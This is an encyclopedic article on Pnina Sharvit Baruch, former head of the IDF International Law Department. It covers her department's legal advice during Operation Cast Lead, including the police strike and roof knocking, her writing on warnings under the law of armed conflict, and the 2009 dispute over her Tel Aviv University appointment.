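# Pnina Sharvit Baruch: military lawyer, negotiator and scholar of law and national security

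## Who is Pnina Sharvit Baruch, and what did she do before heading the department?

Pnina Sharvit Baruch is an Israeli lawyer who spent twenty years in the International Law Department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), whose officers advise the army and the government on what international law permits. She left in 2009 as a colonel and head of the department, and since 2012 she has worked at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv. Most of the argument about her goes back to a few weeks at the end of her service, when her department advised the army on Operation Cast Lead, the Israeli operation in Gaza of December 2008 and January 2009. Tel Aviv University appointed her to teach law that January. Critics held that she had given legal approval to the killing of civilians. *IDF Lawyers Now Coming Under Fire for Their Counsel During Gaza Conflict*,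 published in The Forward that spring, reported that others saw her as representing the force of law inside the army.

She earned an LL.B. and an LL.M. from Tel Aviv University, both magna cum laude. She joined the department in 1989 and became a member of the Israeli bar in 1991, according to *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, a curriculum vitae on the website of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (IJL).

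### The department she joined

The Military Advocate General's Corps is the legal branch of the IDF, and its officers prosecute soldiers and advise commanders. Its International Law Department (some sources call it a division) handles treaties, occupation, the law of the sea and the laws of armed conflict, the international rules on how armies may fight, also called international humanitarian law. Feldman and Blau (2009), in *Consent and advise*, an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, found the department in a neglected building in Tel Aviv's defence compound. Until about 1990 it was called the International Law Branch, whose Hebrew abbreviation is a word meaning "imbecile". It was renamed after a senior officer demanded a change.

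The department was also tiny in 1989, with five lawyers compared with twenty in 2009, according to *The Struggle for Legitimacy* (Craig, 2011), a doctoral thesis on Israel's military lawyers for which Sharvit Baruch gave an interview.

*Submission to the International Commission of Inquiry* (Cohen, 2015), a paper for the United Nations inquiry into the 2014 Gaza war, traces the work of those five lawyers to 1967, when Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip and its Supreme Court agreed to review the army's actions there. Commanders found that judges could overturn their decisions, so they began to ask lawyers before acting. The lawyers advised on running the occupation and, later, on peace agreements, but little on combat. When Sharvit Baruch arrived, the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 1987 to 1993, was in its second year, and the army treated it as a problem of public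 order. Daniel Reisner, who joined the department in 1985 and became its head in 1995, told Craig that the Israeli army's rules for opening fire at the time resembled the British army's in Northern Ireland.

There were occasional exceptions. In 1988 the navy took Reisner on a mission to intercept a ship carrying Palestinian refugees, so that he could tell the flotilla's commander whether the sailors were allowed to shoot back. Saboteurs crippled the ship in harbour in Cyprus, so the question never came up. But he remembered thinking that this was a different kind of law from the one he practised in his office. In the early 1990s he started pressing the army to accept legal advice on operations as a "product" the department could offer.

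Military lawyers face a difficulty because their client, the army, also employs and promotes them. The IDF addresses this with a separate chain of command, in which Corps lawyers answer to the Military Advocate General rather than to the commander of the district where they serve. According to standing orders cited by Cohen, the Advocate General is subordinate only to the law in professional matters. On legal questions, the Advocate General also answers to the Attorney General, a civilian. Cohen had earlier considered the defence minister's power to appoint the Advocate General a weakness, but by 2015 he thought the position much improved.

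This kind of independence doesn't make the department neutral. *International Law Division* (2021), the IDF's own account of the unit, gives its mission as helping the army achieve its objectives in accordance with the law. An officer of the department told Feldman and Blau more bluntly that the aim was to give the army the tools to win lawfully, not to restrain it.

### Distinction and proportionality

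Advice about attacks mostly applies two rules. Distinction requires an army to aim its attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

If a militia keeps rockets in a warehouse next to a bakery, the principle of distinction allows the air force to aim at the warehouse but not the bakery. The commander still has to consider the bakery, because the blast will reach it. The strike may be lawful at four in the morning, when one baker is inside, but a crime at noon, when sixty people are queuing outside.

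Whether an attack violates the proportionality rule depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a terrible result doesn't by itself prove a violation, and good luck doesn't excuse a reckless order. The rule's standard wording comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel never joined the treaty, but as Craig notes, the rule is generally understood to be customary law, which binds states whether they sign or not.

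Neither rule sets a number. In 2002 an Israeli team under Major General Amos Yadlin, with Reisner among its members, tried to find one. Feldman and Blau describe an exercise in which a Palestinian man in Gaza is certain to kill an Israeli man tomorrow, and a missile is the only chance to stop him. How many other Palestinian men, all unmarried and aged between 18 and 45, may the missile kill? The members wrote their answers on slips of paper. The answers ranged from zero to "as many as needed", and the average was 3.14. Reisner had written two. He concluded that a commander has to ask the question before every attack, even though he didn't know the right answer himself. Years later, in The Jerusalem Post's *Meet the godfather of Israeli experts on international law and war crimes*, he called the law of proportionality far too vague to be useful.

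### From the office to the operations room

As late as the 1990s, no lawyer from the department gave advice during an operation, according to Cohen. The lawyers drafted rules of engagement and reviewed some plans in advance, but pressure for more legal involvement was growing. In 1996 Israeli shells hit a UN compound at Qana in Lebanon, killing about a hundred civilians sheltering there, and the army needed lawyers to help respond to the charges that followed.

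The large change came in 2000. That July, Reisner, acting as Prime Minister Ehud Barak's lawyer for the peace process, warned the army's operations staff that war would probably follow if the Camp David summit failed. He told The Jerusalem Post that soldiers at Joseph's Tomb in Nablus had come under fire from Palestinian policemen and hadn't known whether they were allowed to shoot back. So the army drew up new rules, to take effect only when the chief of staff declared that an armed conflict had begun. The second intifada broke out in September, and Chief of Staff Shaul Mofaz signed the order.

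Under the old police rules, a soldier could use live fire in self-defence or, after a warning shot, to make an arrest. In an armed conflict, he may also attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat to him. Sharvit Baruch, who watched the change from inside the department, told Craig in May 2009 that military lawyers had played no part in operations during Israel's conflict in Lebanon between 1982 and 2000. She recalled that their new role grew out of the second intifada, when the army found that the regulations governing the occupation no longer fitted what Israel was calling a war.

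Targeted killing made the lawyers hard to do without. Israeli forces shot dead Thabet Thabet, a Fatah official in the West Bank, in December 2000, and accusations of murder followed. The army then asked the department point blank whether it could lawfully set out to kill a particular person. The department's opinion, written in early 2001 and still classified when Reisner described it to Craig, said yes, on five conditions:

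- The target had to be an actual terrorist or a commander of terrorists, which ruled out political and religious leaders.
- There had to be no workable way of arresting him.
- The attack had to be proportionate.
- It could take place only where Israel did not hold responsibility for security.
- A minister had to approve it.

The opinion was an odd mixture of the laws of armed conflict and the law that governs policing. The laws of armed conflict don't oblige an army to arrest an enemy fighter before shooting at him, and a police force could never accept the deaths of bystanders as proportionate. The opinion left commanders with so many judgments to make that they wanted a lawyer in the room.

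One of Reisner's cases shows what the lawyer did there. Three militants were holding a Palestinian who worked as an Israeli agent, and the army expected them to kill him after the interrogation. Officers wanted to fire a missile into the apartment with the agent still inside. Their analysts put the chance of destroying or badly damaging the apartment next door at 80 percent, and nobody knew who was in it. Reisner spent fifteen minutes collecting facts from a drone and another agent on the ground, such as whether there was washing on the line, and the neighboring apartment looked empty. He told the officers that the attack wasn't "an obvious no", but that it would be hard to defend if they turned out to be wrong. They took this as permission, and only a delay in getting a minister's approval stopped the strike.

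The Forward calls the lawyers' role advisory, but Reisner and Ephraim Sneh, a former deputy defence minister, both told Craig that an operation did not go ahead if the lawyers called it unlawful. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, because the commander still made the decision, and was responsible for it, when the lawyers did not rule an attack out. How much the lawyers restrained attacks therefore depended largely on how often they objected, and Craig concluded from his case studies that they read the law permissively.

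Outsiders did not readily accept the new approach either. In April 2001, Reisner explained it to George Mitchell, the former US senator leading an international committee on the violence. The committee rejected it and urged Israel to return to law enforcement. Reisner says the attacks of 11 September changed American minds.

Accounts differ on why the army wanted lawyers so badly. Craig stresses the Supreme Court, where human rights groups challenged the killings in January 2002. Reisner told Feldman and Blau that commanders started asking where their own lawyer was after they heard about plans for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals in The Hague for war crimes and other grave crimes. Both explanations are plausible, but Craig and Cohen relied heavily on interviews with former military lawyers, who had good reason to remember the army needing them.

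### At the negotiating table

For much of this period, starting in 1993, Sharvit Baruch was also a legal adviser in Israel's delegations to talks with the Palestinians. That year Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first of the Oslo Accords, which set up limited Palestinian self-government. Her curriculum vitae at the IJL also lists her as a "senior member" of the delegations. None of her biographies names a specific agreement or round of talks with the Palestinians that she worked on, so she can't be credited with any part of the agreements of the 1990s.

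The work such a lawyer did is easier to establish. The IJL's *Adv. Daniel Reisner* describes her superior as a negotiator, legal adviser and drafter in the same talks. The drafting was intricate because the agreements divided authority without creating a state. They split the West Bank into three zones. In Area A, the new Palestinian Authority ran both civil affairs and security. In Area B, it ran civil affairs while Israel kept control of security. In Area C, Israel kept security and the two sides shared out civil powers. Each boundary needed clauses on jurisdiction, meaning whose police could arrest a suspect and whose courts could try him. It also needed rules on security liaison, so that two armed forces working a few streets apart had agreed ways to contact each other. INSS's *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, her official biography there, lists security liaison and border demarcation, the fixing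 of an agreed line on the ground, among the subjects on which she advised as head of the department.

The 2001 opinion on targeted killing drew on these clauses. Its fourth condition was that Israel could strike only in areas where it was not responsible for security, and the Oslo map determined which areas those were.

In 2000 she was also legal adviser to the security committee in Israel's negotiations with Syria. The main issue was the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and the talks ended without a treaty.

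Her biographies differ on when her part in the talks with the Palestinians ended. The IJL's *Adv. Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, a later page than her curriculum vitae, and ICC Forum's *Profile of Invited Expert “Baruch”* both give the years 1993 to 2006. The curriculum vitae says she took part from 1993, "including all subsequent contacts", and gives no end date. *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, from Forum Dvorah, an Israeli organisation of women in foreign policy and security, says only that she took part from the start of the talks. The end date matters a little because Israel and the Palestinians negotiated seriously again in 2007 and 2008, while she was running the department.

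The record may be so thin partly because of the job itself. Aharoni (2011), in *Gender and “Peace Work”*, found that women in the Oslo-era delegations served as mid-level negotiators, legal and professional advisers, spokeswomen and secretaries, and remained largely invisible in the public history of the talks. This finding covers the delegations as a whole, and "senior member" suggests that Sharvit Baruch ranked higher than most, but legal adviser is one of the backstage posts Aharoni describes.

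According to the Mediterranean Women Mediators Network's *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, she has since joined a network of women mediators to work for the wider inclusion of women in the region's negotiations, and she has also taken part in several rounds of "track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings with Palestinian counterparts. In IAI's *Pnina Sharvit Baruch* (2026), a podcast episode from an Italian institute of international affairs, she drew on her years in negotiations to discuss trust and personal relationships between negotiators, and how hard it is to keep deeply divided societies talking.

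She says she succeeded Reisner as head of the department in 2003, but The Forward reports that he held the post until 2004. A handover around the turn of the year would explain the difference and fit INSS's statement that she was head for "five years".

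## What did she do as head of the International Law Department?

Sharvit Baruch led the department during the wars in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009. In wartime she was responsible for the lawyers who worked beside commanders, as well as for the department's usual advisory work. *IDF International Law Department*, a Powerbase wiki page, describes a team of legal advisers who join headquarters across the army during a conflict, under the department's supervision.

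These lawyers worked much closer to the fighting in Gaza than they had in Lebanon. In 2006 they worked at general headquarters and, less closely, at Northern Command, but the divisions had none. The Winograd Commission, which investigated that war for the government, disliked even this much legal involvement. It feared that ministers and commanders would pass their responsibility to lawyers, and it wanted soldiers in the field to concentrate on fighting. The army nevertheless expanded the lawyers' role, and by December 2008 the divisions had them too. Sharvit Baruch told Craig that the attorney general had encouraged the change, with informal support from Aharon Barak, the former president of the Supreme Court.

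For Operation Cast Lead she added six or seven lawyers to her usual twenty, enough to keep a lawyer at headquarters around the clock. Another lawyer worked with the officers who coordinated humanitarian aid. But Yoav Gallant, the general in charge of Southern Command, distrusted legal advisers, according to Feldman and Blau, and his command left its own adviser out of the main assessment before the offensive. Relations improved somewhat during the operation.

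### How a planned target reached the lawyers

Intelligence officers proposed targets for the "target bank", a list of places the air force might later attack. They might propose a house in Gaza, for example, if they believed Hamas was storing rockets in its cellar. The operations staff discussed these proposals every Wednesday. Before the meeting, the department received the list of proposed targets and the intelligence on each one, and its lawyers prepared a visual presentation. Feldman and Blau report that discussing a target usually took five to fifteen minutes.

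At this stage the lawyers mainly considered distinction, which meant asking whether the house had lost its protection as a civilian building. If the meeting approved the house, it went into the target bank. Attacking it took a second decision during the war, and Sharvit Baruch told Craig that lawyers took part in that one too. They now had to consider proportionality, including whether fewer people would be at home during the day or at night and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Targets that the army discovered during the operation went through the same process if the attack could wait until the next day.

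Fifteen minutes is not long for a hard case, although the lawyers had seen the file beforehand and an argument could continue for months. Sharvit Baruch said that the army followed her department's advice, and that she knew of targets it had cancelled and attacks it had changed. David Benjamin, a retired colonel who had advised commanders in Gaza, told Craig the same. He also said that an adviser eats and sleeps alongside the soldiers, and that the atmosphere can get ugly when some of them are killed. One officer involved in operations told Feldman and Blau that lawyers with objections "definitely came under pressure to produce a positive bottom line". These accounts are compatible, because an army can obey every legal opinion and still work hard to influence what the opinion will be.

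### Advice once the fighting had started

The process was designed for attacks that could wait. Sharvit Baruch called the targets of more urgent attacks "short cycle" targets. For example, soldiers under fire from a building might ask for an air strike, or someone might spot a truck that seemed to be carrying missiles. She told Craig that no lawyer took part in these decisions, and that the truck might turn out to be carrying gas bottles, as had once happened. The brigades fighting on the ground had no lawyers with them. Craig believes that the vast majority of attacks in Cast Lead were rapid responses of this kind.

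Other accounts of the lawyers' role in combat don't quite agree with hers. Feldman and Blau found that advisers in the Gaza Division helped to authorise "chance" targets, such as squads launching rockets. But according to JURIST's *Israel military chief orders legal consultations during future conflicts* (2010), commanders rarely consulted lawyers after combat began. In January 2010 the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, ordered commanders to consult them during future fighting, reportedly against the wishes of several commanders. Perhaps only a minority of chance targets reached a lawyer at division headquarters, since Ashkenazi would have had little need to give the order if lawyers had routinely taken part in such decisions.

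What every commander did have was a legal annex to the general staff's order for the operation. Feldman and Blau describe its main requirements:

- Commanders had to investigate every suspected war crime.
- Where two courses of action met the military need, they had to choose the one that did less damage to uninvolved people's property.
- They had to consult the Military Advocate General or the department each time before using cluster bombs, incendiary munitions such as phosphorus, anti-personnel mines or booby traps.
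- They had to warn civilians near a target as far as possible, unless a warning might endanger the action or the troops.

Sharvit Baruch discussed the annex in a June 2009 conference talk, published in *Hamas, the Gaza War and Accountability, under International Law* (Amidror, Fletcher and colleagues, 2011). She said the lawyers also checked the operative parts of the orders, but she insisted that an adviser must not replace the commander. Two commanders might weigh the same facts, reach different conclusions about proportionality, and both act lawfully.

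The annex did not always have much effect in practice. Soldiers reported destroying whole streets, and the department pressed for a stricter procedure for approving demolitions. Its lawyers also raised concerns about delays in evacuating wounded Palestinians, some of whom had been trapped in their homes for days.

At the same time, they approved looser rules for opening fire. Feldman and Blau suggest that this may explain why soldiers fired a mortar, an inaccurate weapon, at a target beside a United Nations school where Palestinians were sheltering. The army found that the shell had landed 30 metres off target. According to Palestinian reports, about 40 people died. Craig cites what appears to be the same incident as a decision soldiers made without a lawyer. Both accounts may be right, since lawyers who approve general rules influence many shots they never hear about.

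### The strike on the police

Israel began the operation late in the morning of 27 December 2008 by bombing police stations across Gaza. At the Arafat City police headquarters, three missiles hit a yard full of policemen. The United Nations fact-finding mission counted 48 men killed on the spot and two who died later. Craig puts the death toll at the headquarters at 99, possibly because bombs also hit other parts of the compound. The mission reported 248 policemen killed during the whole operation, a figure from the Gaza authorities.

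The army had begun arguing months earlier over Military Intelligence's wish to attack what it believed would be the graduation ceremony of a police course. According to Feldman and Blau, the planners easily got approval to bomb the site, but the department at first objected to killing the graduates because it feared violating international law. One officer recalled the problem that the men were apparently civilians that day and would become legitimate targets the next. Military Intelligence kept up the pressure, and the department eventually approved the strike.

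Police officers are normally civilians, but the department expected the Hamas police to fight if Israel invaded Gaza, so it treated them as part of the enemy's army. By its reasoning, Israel could target any policeman for belonging to the force, as it could an enemy soldier in wartime, without evidence about him as an individual. An unnamed senior officer in the department explained this to Feldman and Blau. Sharvit Baruch told Craig that she couldn't discuss particular operations, so her own part in the argument is unknown.

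Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, accepted that a police force under Hamas might have a combat role, but he was troubled by the reliance on what the men would do later. He told Feldman and Blau that, by that logic, little distinguished the police from Israeli reservists, or even from 16-year-olds whom the army would draft in two years. He wanted to limit attacks to people in active service.

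Israel published its official defence, *The Operation in Gaza*, in July 2009. According to Craig's summary of it, Hamas had formed the police from its Executive Force, whose leader had described its members as resistance fighters. They had machine guns and anti-tank weapons and were under orders to fight Israeli troops. If the facts are right, this is a better argument than the one about future recruits. It does not fully answer Shany, though, because an Israeli reservist also has a duty to fight when the enemy comes.

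The president of the United Nations Human Rights Council had set up the fact-finding mission that April under Richard Goldstone, a South African judge. Israel refused to cooperate with it. The mission found no evidence that Hamas had incorporated the police into its armed forces, and concluded that they were civilians. Some of them may have belonged to the Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas. But the mission held that even if Israel had been aiming only at those men, the attack was unlawful because the deaths of the others were disproportionate. Crimes of War (2009) noted that the mission did not claim its findings met the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

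Craig points out that the two sides disagreed more about facts than about law. Both accepted that police are normally civilians. The mission believed its Hamas witnesses, who said the force did only police work, while Israel relied on the force's history and its members' own statements. A police spokesman also told the mission that the men were serving officers on a training course, and Craig thinks Israeli intelligence probably mistook the event for a graduation ceremony. If so, the worry about men who were one day short of joining the police was irrelevant, and the case depended entirely on whether the police were a fighting force.

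The department also had doubts about attacking government buildings, but approved the attacks using similar reasoning. On 31 December the air force hit the Palestinian Legislative Council and the Ministry of Justice. Israel argued that Hamas was a terrorist organisation whose civilian and military activities could not be separated in the way a legitimate government's could. It did not claim that Hamas kept weapons or planned attacks in either building. The United Nations mission called Israel's argument "dangerous". It replied that every government rules through ministries and assemblies, and that the law allows an attack only on a building that makes an effective contribution to military action. Israel's case is weaker here than for the police, because it offered no comparable evidence about how Hamas used these two buildings.

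### Roof knocking and the people who stay

The department's officers proudly told Feldman and Blau that they had persuaded the army to use "roof knocking" in the operation. In this method, an aircraft fires a small munition at the roof of a building to make the people inside leave before the real attack. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) traces it to earlier strikes in Gaza, when some residents ignored telephone warnings and neighbours came to join them as shields. *The Practice of "Roof Knocking" from the Perspective of International Law* (Avner Shemla Kadosh, INSS, 2021) instead dates its first use to Cast Lead.

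Roof knocking was meant to be the last in a series of warnings. The army dropped leaflets and made radio broadcasts, then telephoned people in the building. If they stayed, it fired at the roof and watched from the air to see whether they left. The commander then had to decide whether the attack would still be proportionate. By Israel's count, the army made about 165,000 telephone calls and dropped 2.5 million leaflets during the operation. Many civilians still died, nearly 1,000 by the Palestinians' count and 300 by Israel's, according to The Forward's *New Government Gaza Report Cites International Law To Defend Actions*.

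The attack on the home of Nizar Rayan, a senior Hamas leader, on 1 January 2009 shows how the system could fail. The State of Israel said that his house was part of a weapons store, and that the army had telephoned the residents and fired warning shots thirteen and nine minutes before the strike. Surveillance showed a group of people leaving, so the army concluded that the buildings were empty. Rayan and members of his family were still inside. A senior officer of the department told Feldman and Blau instead that the family had left and then come back too late for anyone to stop the attack. Asked about the eleven people who died with Rayan, the officer said he would have advised against the strike if he had known.

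The same newspaper investigation quotes a senior officer of the department as saying that people who enter a house despite a warning are voluntary human shields, and that the army need not take them into account even if it knows they are there. The officer also said that people who return to protect their own home are taking part in the fighting. Reisner disagreed, saying that a person standing on a roof remains a civilian. An attack on the building might lawfully kill him, he said, but he could not be its target.

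If ten people stood on the roof of a building where rockets were stored, a commander weighing proportionality could leave them out altogether on the officer's view, but would have to count all ten on Reisner's. The air force did not always act on the officer's harsher view. In Amidror and colleagues, Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador, describes a video from the first day of the operation in which residents run up to the roof after a warning and the air force calls off the strike.

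In their article, Sharvit Baruch and Neuman called it "incontrovertible" that civilians who ignore a warning remain civilians, and said that commanders must count them. But they said they were not addressing voluntary human shields, the case the unnamed officer had been talking about.

### When must an army warn?

Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, a lieutenant colonel in the IDF, wrote as practitioners. They were also defending her department's work, since it had helped draft the warnings in both wars. Additional Protocol I requires an "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Sharvit Baruch and Neuman accept this rule as customary law, and most of their argument is about what its terms require.

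Under their narrow reading of "affect", an army has to warn people whom the attack may kill or injure, but not people who may lose only an empty house or their electricity. If there is reasonable doubt about the danger, it should warn.

Whether a warning is effective depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when giving it, not on how many people survive. It has to reach those in danger in a language they understand, early enough for them to get out but not so early that they stop believing it. In 1999, NATO bombed the television station in Belgrade eleven days after the Yugoslav authorities had received a warning. Staff had left the building but had since gone back to work.

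Goldstone's mission wanted the army to tell civilians, as far as possible, which place it would attack and where they could find safety. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman disagreed, arguing that the defending side has the main duty to shelter its own people and that an attacker seldom knows enough to direct them. They allowed an exception where people could not protect themselves without instructions and the attacker could give those instructions without harming its military aims. In a place as crowded as Gaza, that exception could cover a great many cases.

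An army may attack without warning if it needs surprise, if a warning would endanger its forces, or if it lacks the time or means to warn people. On the first night of the 2006 war, Israel bombed long-range rockets that Hezbollah had hidden mostly in residential buildings. Israel expected the strikes to kill or wound many civilians, but it gave no warning because Hezbollah would have moved the rockets.

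A good reason for silence doesn't make the attack lawful, however. If a surprise attack on a weapons store would kill too many civilians, the commander can't carry it out. He may warn them and accept that the enemy will remove some of the weapons. The strike would then destroy less but kill far fewer people, so it could be proportionate. The authors therefore say that warnings help both sides, because civilians get a chance to escape and the army can attack places it would otherwise have to leave alone.

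They also argued that Israel's phone calls and repeated warnings went beyond its legal duty. In their view, this practice should not bind other armies, or Israel itself in a later war, because Israel had unusually good intelligence on Gaza and acted partly for moral and policy reasons.

### The dispute over roof knocking

Goldstone's mission rejected roof knocking because people under bombardment could not be expected to recognise one small explosion as a warning, and because firing at an occupied building was itself an attack on the civilians inside. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman answered the second objection by arguing that if the building is a lawful target, so is its roof, and any danger to the people inside is a matter of proportionality. Their argument is sound on that point, but it doesn't resolve the first objection, since the people inside may still not understand that the shot is a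 warning.

A second United Nations commission, which reported in 2015 on the 2014 Gaza war, found cases where this had happened. Residents of lower floors might think the warning was for another building. The commission also thought the usual gap of three to five minutes was too short for families with children, or for elderly and disabled people.

In an article for INSS, Shemla Kadosh defends the practice against both reports. He argues that the shot is clear enough because other warnings come before it, and that the army can watch the building and wait if people are still leaving. He says a much longer delay would let Hamas remove its weapons and might lead residents to think the danger had passed. He also cites the United States' use of a similar method against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria as evidence that it works.

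The point about timing is good. The rest is less convincing, because Shemla Kadosh concedes that the shot was sometimes the first warning people received. He blames Hamas for obstructing the other warnings, but a family that has had no telephone call is just as confused whoever is to blame. He also mentions that a warning shot apparently killed two youths on a roof in Gaza in 2018. He treats this as a rare accident, and it may have been, but it makes it hard to argue that the shot is only a message.

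He also suggested that roof knocking could count as a precaution, whether or not it is also a warning, because the same treaty article requires armies to choose means of attack that reduce harm to civilians. This would avoid part of the dispute. Israel's report on the 2014 war had already reclassified the practice in this way.

### Did the department read the law too permissively?

One lawyer who followed the department's opinions told Feldman and Blau that it was more militant than any other legal body in Israel. Orna Ben-Naftali, dean of law at the College of Management, argued that if lawyers can treat most of the adult men and most of the buildings in Gaza as legitimate targets, the law no longer protects anyone and only legitimizes force. Shany told The Forward that soldiers are more likely to commit abuses when distinctions are too fine even for lawyers to apply.

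Emmanuel Gross, a former military judge, agreed that the army's lawyers had become more flexible but thought they were right to, because the army's enemies hid among civilians. Reisner denied that the lawyers had become less careful, though he said he would forbid only what was clearly illegal: "I do not stop at gray". He also told Feldman and Blau that "international law progresses through violations", meaning that an act becomes lawful once enough states have done it.

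Sharvit Baruch put a milder version of this idea to the conference in June 2009, in a talk printed in Amidror and colleagues. She rejected the claim that fighting terrorist groups required new laws of war. States adapt the existing rules to new situations, she said, and the law develops through what they do and how they explain it. Her example was targeted killing, which Israel and the United States had helped to make acceptable in less than ten years. She urged Israelis to publish more about their practice to influence the law. Her article with Neuman did this, but it also argued that Israel's generous warnings should create no new duty. The two positions are legally consistent, because custom binds states only when they act from a sense of obligation, but together they would let Israeli practice loosen the rules more easily than tighten them.

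She denied bending the law for the army. She told Craig that she saw herself as a lawyer for the state, whose job was to help the army reach its goals by legal means and to refuse when no legal means existed. She also disagreed with Asa Kasher, a philosopher who had worked on the IDF's ethical code, when he argued that soldiers should not risk their lives to spare enemy civilians.

Her successor, Liron Libman, gave some support to the view that the law restrained the army. In The Jerusalem Post's *Fighting wars in a minefield of lawyers*, he said that generals had absorbed the law so thoroughly that they often decided against attacks themselves. Craig, who judged the department permissive, acknowledged that he could study only the attacks that went ahead, because the army kept its rules of engagement secret and did not publish the operations its lawyers had stopped. Sharvit Baruch's statement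 that the lawyers did stop some operations is therefore difficult to check, as is any claim about how often they did so.

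## Why was her appointment at Tel Aviv University disputed?

In January 2009 Tel Aviv University appointed Sharvit Baruch to teach international law from the spring semester. She probably retired from the army in February or early March, though none of her biographies gives the date. On 8 February, Cook's report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *Appointment of colonel angers university's faculty* (2009), still called her the army's senior adviser on international law. By her first class in March, The Jerusalem Post was calling her a reserve colonel.

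The dispute began when Haaretz reported that her department had approved attacks in Gaza, including the strike on the police ceremony. Several lecturers wrote to Hanoch Dagan, the dean of law, demanding that he cancel the appointment, according to Israel National News, a right-wing outlet that called the lecturers extremists. Haim Gans, a law professor who led the protest, described her approach to international law as "devious jurisprudence that permits mass killing", and objected on moral grounds that "somebody who authorised these actions is teaching the law of war".

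Haaretz sided with the lecturers. Its editorial objected that she had sanctioned the killing of hundreds of civilians, many of them children, women and elderly people. BRICUP, a British group that campaigns for an academic boycott of Israel, reprinted part of the editorial.

The government responded quickly. Ehud Olmert, prime minister during the operation, said that Israel would stop supporting institutions that discriminated against officers because of their military service. Cook reported this as a threat to the law faculty's budget, but the statement BRICUP quotes applied to "any university" that disqualified lecturers on such grounds before an examination of their service had finished. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, told the university that he took the attempts to remove her "very seriously". He said that he was responsible for the army's actions in Gaza.

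Ministers were also worried about legal action abroad. A Spanish judge had opened an investigation into Israeli actions in Gaza under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country's courts try certain grave crimes committed in other countries. The ICC's prosecutor was considering a Palestinian group's petition against Israeli commanders. Cook reported that officials feared the revelations about Sharvit Baruch's role would help such cases. If an Israeli university had dropped her over the same accusations, it would have seemed to agree with them.

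The university refused to cancel the appointment. It called pluralism its "heart and soul" and promised not to give in to pressure from any side. It said it would not assess its lecturers' legal, political or moral positions as long as these were lawful and within the accepted bounds of democratic societies. But its president, Zvi Galil, phoned the cabinet secretary to reassure the government that most of the staff did not share Gans's opinions.

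Galil was probably right about the staff. Daphna Golan, a programme director at the Hebrew University's Minerva Center for Human Rights, disliked the universities' closeness to the army, but she too told Cook that most Israeli academics supported the appointment. She thought the backlash had frightened even Gans into silence.

On Thursday 5 March, dozens of students gathered outside Sharvit Baruch's classroom to protest at her first class. The university had put guards at the entrance, but she went in through a back door. Im Tirtzu, a nationalist organisation, led a counter-demonstration with a sign welcoming her to the new semester, and two members of parliament from the right-wing Likud party, Danny Danon and Tzipi Hotovely, came to support it. A few hours later Barak defended her again, praising her as a talented officer who had done her job very professionally and had constantly weighed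 the army's activities against the limits of international law.

### The arguments about the appointment

Her opponents said that she had approved unlawful killing and that anyone who had done so should not teach the law of war. The death toll alone could not prove the first claim. *Dynamics of Law, Organisation and Morality in Contemporary Warfare* (Geva 2011), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with the department's lawyers, cites the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem's count of 1,389 Palestinians killed, 759 of them civilians. But a senior officer of the department told Feldman and Blau that such numbers did not make an action unlawful if the army had met its obligations. Sharvit Baruch told an interviewer that June that harm to uninvolved people did not make an action illegal "or even immoral". The proportionality rule supports them on the legal point.

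The critics had a stronger case against the department's reasoning. Their best example was the police strike, because independent experts had questioned the legal argument for it. Cook, citing Israeli media, wrote that Sharvit Baruch had personally approved the strike. Feldman and Blau attribute the approval only to the department, but as its head she was responsible for its opinions.

There was also her earlier remark, quoted by Israel National News, that if Palestinians launched rockets from built-up areas or made bombs in the basements of apartment buildings, "we are within our rights to shell ...". As quoted, this is a poor summary of the law because it leaves out distinction and proportionality. She may have mentioned them as well, and her later article with Neuman was far more careful.

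Whether any of this made her unfit to teach is a separate question. Shlomo Avineri, a professor writing in Haaretz, called the campaign against her "McCarthyist". He recalled that Professor Yeshayahu Leibowitz had called Israeli soldiers "Judeo-Nazis" and that another lecturer had compared young settlers to the Hitler Youth. These examples show that Israeli universities tolerate offensive opinions, but Gans was complaining about what Sharvit Baruch had done in office. Avineri's closer comparison was to a Yale professor who, while working for the Justice Department, had decided that the Geneva Convention did not apply to American actions in Afghanistan. Nobody, he said, was calling for that professor's dismissal.

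Some students also defended her on grounds of free speech, and the university made a similar argument when it refused to judge its teachers' positions. This was a good reason not to dismiss someone for an unpopular view, but it was less convincing as an account of how a law faculty hires, because the faculty has to consider the quality of a candidate's legal reasoning. Maya Wind later argued in *How Israeli Universities and Legal Scholars Collaborate With Israel's Military* that the university had hired Sharvit Baruch because of the positions it said it would not evaluate.

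Olmert complained that soldiers were being treated unfairly. But "because of their military service" misdescribes the protesters' objection, since they were not trying to keep every former officer out of the university. His other point, that nobody should lose a post before an examination had finished, was stronger, because newspaper reports with anonymous sources are weak grounds for calling someone a war criminal. But the examination he had in mind was unlikely to satisfy her critics. The Forward reported that by late March the army was beginning an internal inquiry into soldiers' allegations, while Attorney General Menachem Mazuz had refused to set up an independent one. Eleven Israeli human rights groups asked him to reconsider.

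Prime Minister Olmert's threat to cut the university's funding also conflicted with the appeals to academic freedom. A university that keeps a lecturer because of such a threat is not choosing freely, even if it would have kept her without it.

### Does a legal adviser share responsibility?

Orna Ben-Naftali, the law dean who had accused the department of legitimising force, told Feldman and Blau that the application of international law in Gaza was laying the groundwork for war crimes and that the legal advisers were culpable. She thought it reasonable to assume that their advice validated offences while ignoring the context in which soldiers committed them. After the demonstration in March, Barak replied that the political leaders, not those serving in the security forces, were responsible for anything that had happened in the operation.

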